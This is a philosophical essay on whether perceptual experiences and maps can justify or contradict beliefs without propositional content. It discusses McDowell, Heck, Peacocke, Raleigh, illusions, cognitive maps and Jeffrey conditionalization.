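Of the four answers, McDowell's original one is the closest to the claim that only propositions can be reasons. He held that a reason for a belief must have propositional content and that this content must be conceptual, and he disagreed with Davidson only about whether experience has such content. He later stopped describing the content of experience as propositional, and Raleigh suggests that McDowell's recent work may be a retreat from inferentialism.

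### Heck and Peacocke: accuracy without concepts

In *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, Heck begins with the example of a yellow cup. On what Heck calls the importation model, seeing that the cup is yellow means having an attitude to the proposition that it is yellow. To form the belief, one simply imports that content from perception into thought, without needing to reason about one's own experience.

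Heck thinks this explanation of how perception justifies belief, though neat, has unacceptable consequences. Every concept in a belief that perception can justify would also have to be able to appear in the content of perception. Any part of experience that a person could not conceptualize would be, in a phrase Heck takes from Immanuel Kant, "nothing to me", because it could make no difference to what the person decided to believe. Someone could still think *about* the non-conceptual parts of an experience, as a whisky drinker might think about the taste of a Laphroaig. But if that were the only way such parts could affect thought, the result would be something like the sense-datum theories that Sellars attacked.

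Whether to accept the importation model depends on what "non-conceptual" means. Importation could still work on the state view, which allows perceptions and beliefs to share one kind of content. The content view denies that they share one kind of content, so its defenders have to explain how perceptions can give reasons for beliefs. Heck also points out that the richness argument supports only the state view. People see shades for which they have no concepts, but this doesn't show that seeing and believing have different kinds of content.

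It is not obvious what it would mean for contents to differ in kind. Heck's explanation starts from how we use contents. We use them to identify beliefs when we explain what people do, as when we say that Bob ran across the room because he believed that his stuffed dinosaur was on the other side. Numbers would be enough to tell beliefs apart, but they wouldn't explain how beliefs are related. Someone who can think that the cup is yellow and that the door is green can normally also think that the cup is green and that the door is yellow. Evans called this pattern the generality constraint, and it makes sense if the contents of beliefs have parts that can be recombined. On this approach, whether perceptions have the same kind of content as beliefs depends on whether they need the same kind of explanation. Heck suggests that this is ultimately a question about what kinds of representation perceptions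 and beliefs involve.

Peacocke describes in more detail what non-conceptual content might be. He starts from the fact that people can perceive the same thing in different ways. In an example from the physicist Ernst Mach, someone can see the same shape as a square or as a regular diamond. A listener who hears middle C together with the F sharp above it can hear the interval as an augmented fourth or as a diminished fifth, even without having learned either term.

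These ways of perceiving things help to fix the accuracy conditions of an experience. Thinking of next Thursday "with trepidation" is different, because the trepidation describes the thinker's attitude and doesn't help to determine which day they are thinking of. If someone sees a tile's shape in a certain way, the tile either is that way or is not, so the experience can be right or wrong even if the perceiver has no concept of the shape.

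According to Peacocke, such an experience can justify a belief because part of having a concept like *square* is being ready to apply it, without inference, when things look a certain way. If the tile is the way it looks, it is square, so the belief is true whenever the experience is accurate. This is entailment in the sense defined earlier, though the two contents are of different kinds.

McDowell objects that this is not enough to give the believer a reason. His example is a skilled cyclist responding to the curves of a road. The curves explain why her movements are right, but they are not normally *her* reasons for making them, because she does not respond to them as reasons. Similarly, he thinks, non-conceptual content can help explain why a belief is correct without being the believer's reason for it.

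Heck disagrees. Heck offers the way the cup looks as a reason for believing that it must be yellow, and can reflect on how it looks before deciding what to believe. In *Nonconceptual Content and the "Space of Reasons"*, Heck (2000) had already argued that a version of Evans's view escapes McDowell's objections. The comparison with the cyclist seems unfair to perceivers, who are usually well aware of how things look to them. But it does show that matching truth conditions are not enough, because an entailment that a person is unaware of may make their belief safe without making it reasonable from their point of view.

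McDowell, Heck and Peacocke all face a further difficulty. Hoping for rain is not a reason to expect it, so a state that justifies a belief apparently has to present its content as true. Briesen, in *Perceptual Justification and Assertively Representing the World*, calls this representing the world assertively and argues that it is hard to define. One suggestion is that the state should have the same "direction of fit" as a belief. A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. This explains why wishes are not evidence, but it does not exclude wild imaginings or mere assumptions.

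Briesen concludes that philosophers who rely on the propositional content of perceptions have more to explain, not that perceptions cannot justify beliefs. Heck thinks that a state can be assertive without having conceptual content. That may well be right, since a hallucinated dagger seems to be there in a way that an imagined one does not, but it doesn't explain what assertiveness is.

Heck and Peacocke accept that experiences justify beliefs through relations between contents. Whether this requires reasons that are not propositions depends on what propositions are. If they are sets of possible worlds, an experience's accuracy conditions already determine a proposition, and nothing else needs to count as a reason. If propositions are structures of concepts, an experience with non-conceptual content can give a reason even though its content is not a proposition.

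### Pryor, Hopp and Raleigh: awareness without inference

Pryor raises a more basic challenge with the example of a headache. Having a headache seems by itself to justify believing that you have one, without your needing to infer the belief from anything. Pryor says that feeling tired justifies believing that you feel tired in the same way, and that imagining your grandmother justifies believing that you are imagining her.

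The imagining probably has content, and may represent her as sitting in a garden. But that content doesn't support the belief that she is imagining, just as the content of the experience of watching traffic doesn't support the belief that one is having that experience.

Pryor calls this kind of justification immediate, meaning that it doesn't depend on having justification for other beliefs. *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist* (Pryor 2000) extends the idea to beliefs about the external world. Pryor allows that perception doesn't give us certainty about our surroundings, and that we could always learn something that undermines the beliefs we base on it. He also grants the sceptic that all our present experiences could be false, and only something with content can be false. Elsewhere he has written of experiences "as of" a proposition. So his account of perception is compatible with the view that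 experiences need propositional content to justify beliefs about the world, even if headaches don't need it to justify beliefs about headaches.

Raleigh and Walter Hopp go further, arguing that perceiving a belief's truth-maker can justify the belief. The truth-maker is whatever in the world makes the belief true, such as the wall's being white. Hopp sees nothing mysterious in this kind of justification. Raleigh argues that the relation between a piece of the world and an accurate judgement about it is as intelligible a basis for justification as the relation between a premise and a conclusion. The person has to be consciously aware of the truth-maker, because everyone stands in countless relations to things they know nothing about, such as being a certain distance from a crater on the far side of the moon, and these relations justify nothing.

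In *The Limits of Experience*, Kriegel objects to theories on which experiences justify beliefs purely because of what they feel like, since it is unclear why having a certain feeling should suggest that a belief about the world is true. His answer is that perceivers also have justified background beliefs that experiences of that kind are a good sign of how things are. The objection is a problem for anyone who thinks the feel of an experience is enough to justify a belief, but it is less of a problem for Hopp, because nobody can be aware of the whiteness of a white wall unless there is a white wall.

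Hopp's view has more trouble with hallucinations. Someone who hallucinates a white wall is not aware of any truth-maker for the belief that the wall is white, but the belief seems as reasonable as it would be if the wall were there. As the freezer example shows, a belief can be rational from a person's point of view even when the facts count against it. Defenders of the view must therefore either explain separately how hallucinations justify beliefs or argue that the hallucinator's belief is not justified.

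### The package behind the screen door

Suppose you are looking at a brown package through a semi-opaque screen door. You see the package and its colour, but the brown seems to belong to the door. Ginsborg (2011), in *Perception, generality, and reasons*, uses this example against philosophers who think that perception presents us with things without representing them as being any particular way. Your experience presents you with both the package and its brownness, but it gives you no reason to believe that the package is brown.

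Ginsborg thinks that something ordinary experience provides is missing here. When you see the package in the open, your experience connects the brownness with the package, roughly as a sentence connects a predicate with its subject. She argues that to connect them in this way is to represent the package as brown, so an experience can rationalize the belief only if it has representational content. In another of her examples, someone hears a muffled voice from the next room, which is in fact Xanthippe scolding Socrates. They hear the event that would make the belief that she is scolding him true, but they have no reason to believe it.

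One of Raleigh's two replies is that things have properties whether or not anyone represents them as having them. Perception might simply present the connection between the package and its colour, along with the package and the colour themselves. The screen might then hide the connection without hiding the package or the colour. Raleigh isn't sure this is the best reply, and it does seem to bring something very like a proposition back into the account. An experience that presents the package's being brown, and not just the package and brownness, presents a fact, and facts have much the same structure as propositions.

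His other reply is that you fail to recognize the package's colour as its own in these conditions. If so, the perceiver's ability to recognize the colour explains why one experience justifies the belief and the other does not, so we need not suppose that the experiences differ in representational content.

French (2020), in *Naive realism, representationalism, and the rationalizing role of visual perception*, offers a simpler explanation. Suppose a child holds up coloured cubes and asks a bored adult what colour they are. The adult says "green" without looking and happens to be right, but the judgement is not rational. It would be rational if the adult looked and the cube looked green. French suggests that the conscious character of the experience, the cube's looking green, is all we need to explain the difference. On this approach, you have no reason to believe that the package is brown,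 because the door looks brown to you and the package doesn't.

Ginsborg could reply that "the cube looks green" already has a subject and a predicate, so the experience must represent the cube as green. But an experience need not share the form of the sentence that describes it. French argues only that experience's power to make beliefs rational doesn't settle whether it has representational content, not that it has none. He seems to be right about that narrower point.

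### The speckled hen

Someone who glances at a hen with 42 visible speckles may be conscious of all of them. The experience then presents both what makes it true that there are exactly 42 speckles and what makes it true that there are more than five. But the glance justifies only the second belief, because the person can recognize that there are more than five speckles but not that there are exactly 42. Being aware of what makes a belief true is therefore not enough to justify it.

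Raleigh's explanation is that people can recognize at sight that there are more than five speckles, but can't recognize that there are exactly 42 without counting. He thinks this ability may just be a background condition that allows the experience to provide a reason, rather than part of the reason itself. In the same way, someone has to understand English to learn from an English newspaper that a bridge has closed, but their knowledge of English is not evidence about the bridge.

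Philosophers who think experience has propositional content also need to say that an experience justifies a belief only if the person can recognize what it represents. Raleigh imagines a woman who has never heard anything and doesn't know that hearing exists. She suddenly has the experience of an ambulance racing past with its siren on. This experience may represent a noisy object moving quickly from left to right, but if she can't tell that it does, it gives her no reason to believe that anything is moving.

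French uses recognition to show how an experience without propositional content could provide a reason with such content. Seeing the green cube supplies input to a capacity for recognition, which produces the propositional state of recognizing that the cube is green. The perceiver can then cite that fact as a reason. Gersel and Thybo Jensen (2018), in *Introduction*, compare this to how a milkman provides nutrition. He does so by bringing milk, which is nutritious, and need not be nutritious himself.

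Raleigh rejects the claim that only propositions can be reasons, and argues that a package itself might count in favour of a belief when someone sees it. French's suggestion about recognition would let an opponent keep that claim, because the reason would be the fact that the cube is green, and the experience would only make that fact available. Either way, an experience without content could help justify a belief.

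However, Raleigh mentions that the ability to recognize a property at sight may be nothing more than the ability to form reliable beliefs about it by looking. If reliability explains why a glance justifies the belief "more than five" but not "exactly 42", it is less clear what awareness contributes in his account.

### Lyons: reliability without reasons

On a simple version of reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Vision in good light is such a process, so a person who sees a door and comes to believe that it is closed can be justified, whether or not the experience gives them a reason.

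*Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Knowledge* contrasts two explanations of how Galileo knew about the moons of Jupiter. "He saw them" seems a good answer. Externalists, including reliabilists, take it to mean that the experience played a causal part in a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Internalists take it to mean that the experience gave him evidence, or a reason, for his belief.

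Lyons accepts what he calls the Belief Principle, that only beliefs can be evidence for other beliefs. This resembles Davidson's view, but Davidson thought that a perceptual belief must get its justification from other beliefs, while Lyons thinks it can be justified without evidence because perception is reliable.

Echeverri, who also defends the Belief Principle, separates two questions: what sort of thing has the right structure to be a reason for a belief, and what makes a belief justified, reasonable or a case of knowledge. The fact that a perceiver's eyes work well is part of the answer to the second question, but nobody would call it the perceiver's reason. Reliability can therefore be combined with any of the other accounts. McDowell or Peacocke could say that experience gives reasons, but gives good ones only when perception is working properly. Lyons's distinctive claim is that perceptual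 beliefs do not need such reasons.

The usual objection is that reliability seems to leave out the perceiver's point of view. People with blindsight have damage to the visual part of the brain and report seeing nothing in some region, but when experimenters press them to guess what is there, they do much better than chance. However accurate these guesses were, they would seem less justified than beliefs based on ordinary seeing. Guesses may not be beliefs, but the philosopher Keith Lehrer gave an example that does involve beliefs. He imagined a man, Mr Truetemp, who has a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. Mr Truetemp doesn't know about the device or why he has these beliefs. They come from a reliable process, but he doesn't seem justified in holding them.

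A reliabilist could require that the process developed through evolution or learning, which would exclude the device. This might give the right verdict, but it does not obviously explain why that verdict is right. Mr Truetemp's beliefs seem unjustified because nothing available to him supports them, and that would still be true if he had been born with the device. Heck considers reliabilism as a way to avoid the problem but rejects it because "the cup looks yellow" seems to give a reason and not merely a cause. Raleigh calls Lyons's position "fairly drastic" for much the same reason.

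Lyons can accept Davidson's claim about reasons, that every rationalizing state is a belief with propositional content. He rejects the further claim that a perceptual belief needs a reason to be justified. Briesen notes that reliabilists usually agree that when a belief *is* based on evidence, the relation between the two is inferential. On this view, the light reaching the eye does not support a belief the way a premise supports a conclusion, and a perceptual belief can be justified without such support.

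## Can a perception or a map contradict a sentence?

Perceptions can also count against beliefs. Someone who believes the car is in the garage will normally change her mind when she opens the door and sees an empty floor. A map that shows the museum south of the river can do the same for someone who thinks it is to the north. The most obvious thing to contradict a sentence is its negation, and it is doubtful that maps and pictures can negate anything. So although it seems natural to say that the experience and the map contradict these beliefs, it is unclear whether they do.

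### Maps without negations

Heck approaches the question through cognitive maps, which people and other animals use to find their way. A person can know how to get somewhere but be able to give directions only by imagining the route. Heck takes this as a sign that having a cognitive map of Boston is quite different from having a collection of beliefs about Boston, even if the two cover the same spatial relations.

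If the content of such a map were a structured proposition, it would presumably be a very long conjunction listing every relation the map shows. The conjuncts would have to come in some order, but the map doesn't favour one order over another. Any choice would be arbitrary because nothing in the map corresponds to it. Heck objects that the structure therefore wouldn't help explain how people use the map, as well as that the content would be indeterminate. The structure of a belief, by contrast, helps explain, for example, why someone who believes that all the bridges are closed, and that this is a bridge, will tend to conclude that this is closed.

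Heck's other argument is that maps don't combine as propositions do. No map is the negation of Heck's mental map of Boston, or the disjunction of that map and Heck's wife's. This would be odd if the contents of maps were structured propositions, since every such proposition has a negation and any two have a disjunction. Heck makes the same objection to treating the contents of maps as sets of possible worlds. Given two maps, a third can presumably depict just the worlds in which both are correct, but no map depicts just the worlds in which at least one is correct.

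Blumson, in *Mental Maps*, answers a related worry that we can divide a map into parts in arbitrary ways. Sentences have the same problem, because "John loves Mary" could consist of "John" and "loves Mary", or of "John loves" and "Mary". Blumson adopts Gareth Evans's solution, which is that the right division matches the separate abilities of the people who understand the sentence. Readers of contour maps, for instance, have a general ability to work out the height of one line from the height of its neighbour. This is a good reply to the claim that maps have no proper parts, but it doesn't supply a negation or an order for Heck's conjuncts.

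Ludwig Wittgenstein similarly concluded that one cannot negate a picture, in a notebook entry of 26 November 1914 published in the Wittgenstein Project's *Tagebücher 1914–1916*. He could deny that a picture was right but not deny the picture itself, and he thought this distinguished pictures from propositions. A picture can serve as a proposition only if we add something that turns it into a statement. Earlier that month he had given examples of this. One can use fencing puppets to show people how *not* to fence, or a model railway to show how two trains must not stand on the tracks. The same puppets in the same positions could also show how to fence, depending on what the teacher uses them for.

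### A cup and a key

A map can contradict a sentence without negating anything, as a small example shows. A cup and a key lie in different cells of a two-by-two grid. The cup can be in any of the four cells and the key in any of the other three, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 arrangements. The full map shows the cup in the north-west cell and the key in the south-east cell, and is accurate in only one arrangement. A second map shows only the cup, in the same cell, and is accurate in three. If all 12 arrangements are equally likely to begin with, the maps bear on some simple sentences as follows.

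| Sentence | True in | Full map | Map showing only the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup is west of the key | 4 of 12 | Entails it | Raises its probability from 1/3 to 2/3 |
| The key is south-east | 3 of 12 | Entails it | Raises its probability from 1/4 to 1/3 |
| The cup and the key are in the same row | 4 of 12 | Contradicts it | Leaves its probability at 1/3 |
| The cup is not north-west | 9 of 12 | Contradicts it | Contradicts it |

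The full map contradicts "The cup is not north-west" because the sentence is false in the only arrangement in which the map is accurate. The map must have accuracy conditions and the sentence must have truth conditions, but the map doesn't need to have a negation. The same would be true of a map-like state in a neural network, if it had accuracy conditions.

Denying something with a map is much harder. Suppose the mapmaker has one marker for the cup and one for the key, and can leave off either or both. That allows 21 maps: 12 that show both objects, 4 with only the cup, 4 with only the key, and a blank one. The 12 possible arrangements of the objects form 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 sets, so most sets have no matching map. A map that shows both objects is accurate in 1 arrangement, a map that shows one object is accurate in 3, and the blank map is accurate in all 12. So no map is accurate in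 just the 9 arrangements where the cup is not north-west, or in just the 11 that the full map excludes.

Camp suggests that a mapmaker could use stripes or flashing lights to show alternatives. If striped cups mean that the cup is in one of the cells where they appear, then a map with striped cups in every cell but the north-west one depicts exactly the 9 arrangements. Stripes still can't depict the 11, because they show only where each object might be, and the 11 arrangements all lack a particular combination, the cup in the north-west *and* the key in the south-east. To depict them, the mapmaker would need something like a screen that flashes several maps in turn to indicate that one of them is right.

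Heck's claim therefore holds for ordinary maps, but not for every device we could build from maps. Camp notes that these devices get their effect from the meanings we assign to the marks rather than from how the marks combine. Positions on the map still stand for positions in the world, but a flash means "or" only because someone decided it should. Wittgenstein would probably have said that this is what must be added to a picture to make it a proposition.

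So a map can be incompatible with a sentence just because it has accuracy conditions, but it needs further resources to express the sentence's denial.

### What a blank space means

The figures for the map showing only the cup depend on how we read its empty cells. If leaving the key off means there is no key, the map is wrong in all 12 arrangements. Many maps seem to work like this, and philosophers call the tendency to read them this way the absence intuition. Casati and Varzi build it into the truth conditions of their maps. On their account, grey patches that stand for mountains are correct only if the grey regions are mountainous and the other regions are not.

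Michael Rescorla uses the absence intuition against the view that colours on a map are predicates, since the sentence "Portugal is mountainous" does not mean that Spain is flat. Aguilera's *Heterogeneous inference with maps* describes another of Rescorla's arguments. Deleting "Jack" from "Jack is hungry" leaves something that is neither true nor false, whereas a map with a marker deleted can still be true or false, and may now show that the thing is absent.

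If Rescorla is right, maps have a limited kind of negation, because by showing where the cup is, a map also shows where it is not. But a map cannot express only that the cup is not north-west, because a map with a blank north-west cell either marks the cup somewhere else or shows that there is no cup.

Camp agrees with Rescorla that maps lack predicates but finds this argument less convincing, because the absence intuition is much weaker for informal maps. If someone sketches the route to a party and marks a petrol station just before an important turn, nobody will conclude that it is the only one on the way. Blumson goes further and explains the intuition as an inference about the mapmaker. If two people are choosing between Spain and Portugal for a holiday and one says that Portugal is too mountainous, the other will gather that Spain isn't, even though nobody has said so. Similarly, we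 assume that a helpful mapmaker would have coloured the gap in a mountain range grey if there were mountains there.

Rescorla objects that this can't explain why a map no longer suggests that there is a gap in the mountains once someone cuts the gap out with scissors. On Blumson's account the cut and uncut maps have the same truth conditions, so Rescorla thinks they should suggest the same things. Blumson replies that the maps still represent different regions, and that we expect mapmakers to mark all the mountains only in the regions they chose to represent. This seems a good answer, and it explains the petrol station too, since we don't expect a host to mark every one. If it is right, the map showing only the cup leaves open where the key is, and the figures in the table don't need to change.

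John Kulvicki has a different explanation, which Camp finds attractive although it still treats markers as predicates. He holds that markers come in families whose members exclude one another. For example, blue for water excludes green for land. A blank counts as another member of the family. This would make incompatibility a basic feature of maps, even though negation is not.

### Has the map already become a proposition?

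Someone who thinks that only propositions can contradict one another may object to the cup and key example, because we compared the map with the sentence by listing the arrangements in which each is correct. If propositions are sets of possible worlds, each list is already a proposition, so we compared two propositions.

On that account, the map is not a counterexample to the claim that only propositional contents can contradict one another. But the account makes this claim very weak, because the claim then rules out contradiction only for states that have no accuracy conditions.

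The objection fails if propositions are structures of concepts. On that view, "The cup is north-west and the key is south-east" and "The cup is north-west and the key is diagonally opposite" are different propositions. Both are true in the same single arrangement, and nothing about the map makes one of them its content rather than the other.

Heck also argues that a set of worlds leaves out something important about what a map represents. Suppose that someone's mental map has the cup in the north-west and the key in the south-east, and she discovers that the cup is actually in the south-west. The sensible revision is to move the cup and leave the key where it is. It would be foolish to also move the key to the north-east for no reason. But if we describe the maps' contents only as sets of arrangements, the two revisions look the same. In each case she replaces a set containing one arrangement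 with a set containing a different one. We have to compare where the objects are within each arrangement to see that only the first revision keeps the key in its original place.

Heck thinks that updating a map can be rational, so we must be able to describe the update as a change in what the map represents and not just as moving a marker. On Heck's view, a map's content is basically a spatial distribution, meaning a layout of things in space. The layout determines a set of possible worlds, but the layout, not the set of worlds, explains why one revision is better than another.

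A defender of possible worlds could add a measure of how similar worlds are and recommend the revision that changes the least. This would work, but the measure would have to depend on where things are in each world, so it would reintroduce the layout. The set of worlds is still enough for contradiction and support, because these depend only on which arrangements the map and the sentence allow.

### Lines that look unequal

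Heck thinks visual experience resembles maps in these respects, since it has no natural division into the parts of a sentence and can have only some kinds of content. If so, visual experience should also be able to contradict a belief without expressing the belief's negation. Visual illusions seem to do this.

Someone who has measured the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion knows they are equal, but one still looks longer to her. Her experience and her belief cannot both be correct, so the experience contradicts the belief.

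She is not being irrational, however. If she *believed* both that the lines were equal and that one was longer, she would have to give up one of these beliefs once she noticed the conflict, but she doesn't have to change how the lines look to her. Her experience is like an out-of-date map in a drawer, which contradicts what its owner believes about the town without making the owner inconsistent. The comparison isn't perfect, because the owner can forget the map, while the lines still seem unequal whenever she looks at them.

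The illusion is awkward for the view that seeing always involves judging that things are as they look. On that view, a person who has measured the lines would judge both that they are equal and that they are not. Ginsborg more cautiously requires such a judgement only of experiences that make a belief rational. She could say that the judgement disappears when the person learns about the illusion. But the lines look just as they did before, so the judgement doesn't seem to be part of how they look.

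### The waterfall illusion

A perception can apparently conflict with itself, too. If someone stares at a waterfall for about a minute and then looks at the rocks beside it, the rocks seem to drift upwards. They also seem to stay where they are, since they get no closer to anything above them. Tim Crane argued in 1988 that this experience has contradictory content, because the same rock seems both to move and to stay still.

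Crane used this to argue that the contents of experiences don't consist of concepts. He relied on a test that goes back to Frege. If someone can rationally think that a thing is F and at the same time think that it is not G, then F and G are different concepts. For example, someone who knows no chemistry can rationally think that a glass contains water and deny that it contains H<sub>2</sub>O. But nobody can rationally think that a rock is both moving and not moving, because that would mean applying and withholding the same concept at once. Yet a rock can *look* both moving and not moving to a rational person. Crane concluded that experience doesn't obey this principle, which governs every state with conceptual content.

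Hugh Mellor replied that the viewer may have two experiences, one of the rock moving and another of it staying still, rather than a single experience with contradictory content. Each could be accurate on its own. People sometimes have two beliefs that contradict each other without believing their conjunction, and perception might be like that.

It is hard to decide between Crane and Mellor without a way to count experiences, and there is no obvious way to do that. The viewer seems to see one rock in one glance, which favors Crane. But suppose the experience has a single contradictory content, and contents are sets of possible worlds. No world contains a rock that is both moving and not moving, so the content would be the empty set. Because the empty set is included in every other set, the experience would entail every proposition. This gives anyone who uses sets of worlds for perceptual content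 a good reason to side with Mellor. On either account, the conflict is within perception, and neither side of it has to be a sentence.

An ordinary paper map can't be inconsistent about where its markers are, because moving one marker changes its distances from all the others at once. But Heck suggests that mental maps might record only the relations between things that are close together, say within ten yards. Those relations could then add up to an impossible layout, like an Escher drawing, without the map's owner ever finding out.

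*Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs* (Peer, Brunec and colleagues, 2020) contrasts map-like representations with graphs, which consist of places joined by paths, and reviews evidence for both. A graph might record that the shop is 100 metres from both home and the school, and that the school is 300 metres from home. If these are straight-line distances, no town could fit all three, although any two are consistent. Whether a spatial representation can contradict itself therefore depends on its format.

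### What it takes to notice a conflict

The owner of such a graph could go years without noticing the contradiction. The contents contradict each other whether or not anyone is aware of it, so we need a further explanation of how people notice it.

Heck gives an example in which perception seems to make this difficult. A viewer sees a ten-by-ten array of patches in various shades of blue. The patches in two opposite corners are exactly the same shade, and her experience represents them as the same, but she may still be unable to say whether they look the same. By contrast, if she believes that her laptop is grey and that her car is grey, she can tell just by thinking that she believes the same thing of both. This suggests that concepts help people notice agreement and conflict, even if contents can agree and conflict without them, because a concept lets someone recognize that two of her states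 concern the same property.

Jarvie (2004), in *Acceptance, Belief and Cognition*, connects noticing a conflict with the ability to change one's mind. Jarvie argues that the senses deliver raw sensations, which the mind must interpret before they become perceptions of anything. If such a mind worked with beliefs, meaning attitudes that take their contents to be true, it could not rationally revise them in response to a new perception. Since people do revise their beliefs, Jarvie concludes that they normally hold ideas in a more neutral way, which Jarvie calls acceptance. On this view, people consider which ideas are true only when they have recognized that some of them conflict and have to make a decision. Even if ordinary belief is more common than this implies, recognition still matters, because seeing the empty garage will not change someone's mind if she doesn't connect it with her belief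 about the car.

People may be able to connect a map with a sentence without first turning the map into sentences. Aguilera describes Sally, who wants to travel from Victoria to Brixton on the London Underground. She has heard that a single journey between zones 1 and 2 costs £5.90 in cash, and she sees on the map that Victoria is in zone 1 and Brixton in zone 2. She concludes that her journey will cost £5.90. She needs both the sentence and the map to reach this conclusion. Aguilera sees no reason to assume that Sally must first put the map's information into words, since she already has the information from the map and translating it would only be extra work.

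Sally could detect a conflict in the same way. If a friend told her that Victoria and Brixton were in the same zone, she would only have to look at where the two labels are on the map. To check the claim this way, she has to know that the labels stand for the stations her friend mentioned, and that a label inside a given band means the station is in the corresponding zone. Aguilera thinks that maps must therefore have a primitive sort of predicate, with the arrangement of the markers playing the role that a word like "in" plays in a sentence. Camp and Rescorla, who use a stricter notion of a predicate, would not call this predication. But they can still accept that Sally only needs to check her friend's claim against the map to find the mistake.

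Sally understands the sentence, so she has concepts to work with. Concepts seem less important for comparing two maps. She can lay one map of the grid over another and see that the cups are in different places. She has to treat both maps as showing the same grid at the same time, since otherwise the difference would not be a conflict. It is less clear that she also needs a thought she could put into words.

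### Negation in animals without language

If that is right, an animal with no language might be able to register that things are not as its map represents them. In his 2003 book *Thinking without Words*, José Luis Bermúdez argued that such an animal could also have a precursor of negation. It could have pairs of contrary concepts, such as *present* and *absent*, or *safe* and *dangerous*. A gazelle could then think of a lion as absent from the waterhole, instead of thinking that it is not the case that the lion is there. Bermúdez did not think that the gazelle could negate a whole thought, because it would have to think about the thought and its truth, and he argued that only creatures with language can think about thoughts.

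This would be enough for some simple reasoning. Suppose an animal expects gazelles to stay away from the waterhole when a lion is there. If it saw a gazelle at the waterhole, it could conclude that the lion is absent. The animal would need only that expectation and the ability to treat presence and absence as excluding each other, even though we would describe the inference using "if" and "not".

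With this proto-negation, an animal could represent the cup as absent from the north-west cell of the grid. That state would be accurate in exactly 9 arrangements, a set that no ordinary map depicts. But the animal could not in the same way rule out only the combination of a cup in the north-west and a key in the south-east, which would leave 11 arrangements. Either object could still be in its cell without the other, so the animal would need a way to deny the two things together. That is closer to the negation of a whole thought, which Bermúdez reserved for creatures with language.

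Blumson notes that Bermúdez also thought maps could not explain reasoning, because they lack the inferential connections that sentences have. This seems too strong if it means that no map follows from another. The full map of the grid entails the map showing only the cup, since the second is accurate whenever the first is. Bermúdez has a better case if he means that maps lack logical words such as "not" and "or", which make some inferences between sentences valid whatever the sentences are about.

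An animal may also manage without any state that represents an absence or an alternative. The Stoic Chrysippus is supposed to have described a hunting dog that loses sight of its prey and reaches a place where three paths meet. It sniffs at two of them, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. The dog appears to reason that the prey took one of the three paths and didn't take the first or the second, so it must have taken the third. Rescorla has suggested that the dog might instead have several mental maps, each with the prey on a different path, and become less confident in some of them as it sniffs. Similarly, a creature that learned the cup isn't north-west could give no credence to the 3 full maps that put it there and 1/9 to each of the other 9. None of its maps would be a negation or a disjunction, but it would expect the cup in the right places.

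## How should beliefs change when no sentence states what was observed?

Someone who learns that the cup isn't in the north-west cell can discard every map that puts it there. But many observations don't rule anything out. A person who glimpses a tablecloth in a dim room may become more confident that it is green, and may be unable to say what about the glimpse favoured green. The standard rule for revising credences works for the first kind of observation but not the second. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule, which doesn't require a sentence stating what the person saw. His rule should appeal to anyone who thinks that experience can support beliefs without having propositional content. But it doesn't cover how the experience changes the credences, and philosophers who try to explain this tend to end up with something that resembles a proposition.

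### Conditionalization and certainty

Bayesians hold that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability, and most of them accept a rule called conditionalization for changing credences. When someone learns a proposition *E* and nothing more, their new credence in any proposition *A* should be their old credence in *A* given *E*:

P<sub>new</sub>(*A*) = P<sub>old</sub>(*A* given *E*) = P<sub>old</sub>(*A* and *E*) / P<sub>old</sub>(*E*)

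In the grid with the cup and the key, the cup is west of the key in 4 of the 12 arrangements. Learning that the cup isn't north-west rules out three arrangements, including two of those four. Credence that the cup is west of the key therefore falls from 1/3 to 2/9.

The rule also gives *E* a new credence of 1, so it applies only when observation makes some proposition certain. In *Imaginary Foundations*, Schwarz (2018) looks for such a proposition in the experience of seeing rain through a window. The experience doesn't make it certain that water is running down the street, because a stream of vodka would look the same. It doesn't make it certain that it is raining either, because the scene could be a film set or the window could be a screen. These possibilities are outlandish, but if he had taken one of them seriously beforehand, looking would not have ruled it out.

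The traditional answer is that the observer becomes certain of how things *appear*. But people can also be ignorant or mistaken about how things appear, like Heck's viewer, who can't say whether two patches of blue look the same. Schwarz adds on his blog that the standard picture assumes perfect sensitivity to the evidence, meaning that a person always updates on *E* if it is true and never does if it is false.

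Jeffrey thought that people often can't state what they observed in a sentence. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, he wrote that "the senses are not telegraph lines" that deliver observation sentences. His example, taken from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, is a recording of someone reading Shakespeare. You know that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and you think each is about equally likely. When you hear the voice, your credence in Gielgud rises to about 0.9. Definite features of the sound rightly caused this change, but you can't describe them in a sentence you fully believe. Such a sentence would be immensely long, and you wouldn't recognize it if someone else wrote it out. Jeffrey thought that people recognize faces, handwriting and familiar foods in much the same way.

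### The tablecloth

Suppose a person knows a tablecloth is green or blue, and has credence 0.3 in green and 0.7 in blue. She glimpses it in dim light, and her credences change to 0.6 and 0.4. She thinks a green cloth has a 0.8 probability of being linen, and a blue one 0.25. How confident should she now be that the cloth is linen?

Before the glimpse, her credence in linen was 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.415. Jeffrey's rule keeps the 0.8 and the 0.25 and replaces only the credences in the colours, so her new credence in linen is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.58.

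The general rule applies to any list of propositions *E*<sub>1</sub>, …, *E*<sub>n</sub> of which exactly one is true. If experience changes their probabilities to *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>n</sub>, then

P<sub>new</sub>(*A*) = P<sub>old</sub>(*A* given *E*<sub>1</sub>) × *x*<sub>1</sub> + … + P<sub>old</sub>(*A* given *E*<sub>n</sub>) × *x*<sub>n</sub>

This is Jeffrey conditionalization. Ordinary conditionalization is the special case in which one of the *x*'s is 1 and the others are 0.

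The rule is correct only if the experience leaves credences *given* each *E*<sub>i</sub> as they were:

P<sub>new</sub>(*A* given *E*<sub>i</sub>) = P<sub>old</sub>(*A* given *E*<sub>i</sub>)

Jeffrey called this condition rigidity. It holds if the person learns about the cloth's colour and nothing else from the glimpse. It fails if she also notices a coarse weave, because she then has a new reason to think the cloth is linen whatever its colour. When rigidity holds, Jeffrey's rule follows from the laws of probability. Those laws require her new credence in linen to be an average of her new credences in linen given each colour, weighted by her new credences in the colours. Rigidity means that the conditional credences haven't changed, so she can use the old ones. Jeffrey points out that ordinary conditionalization depends on the same condition, so neither rule is right in every case.

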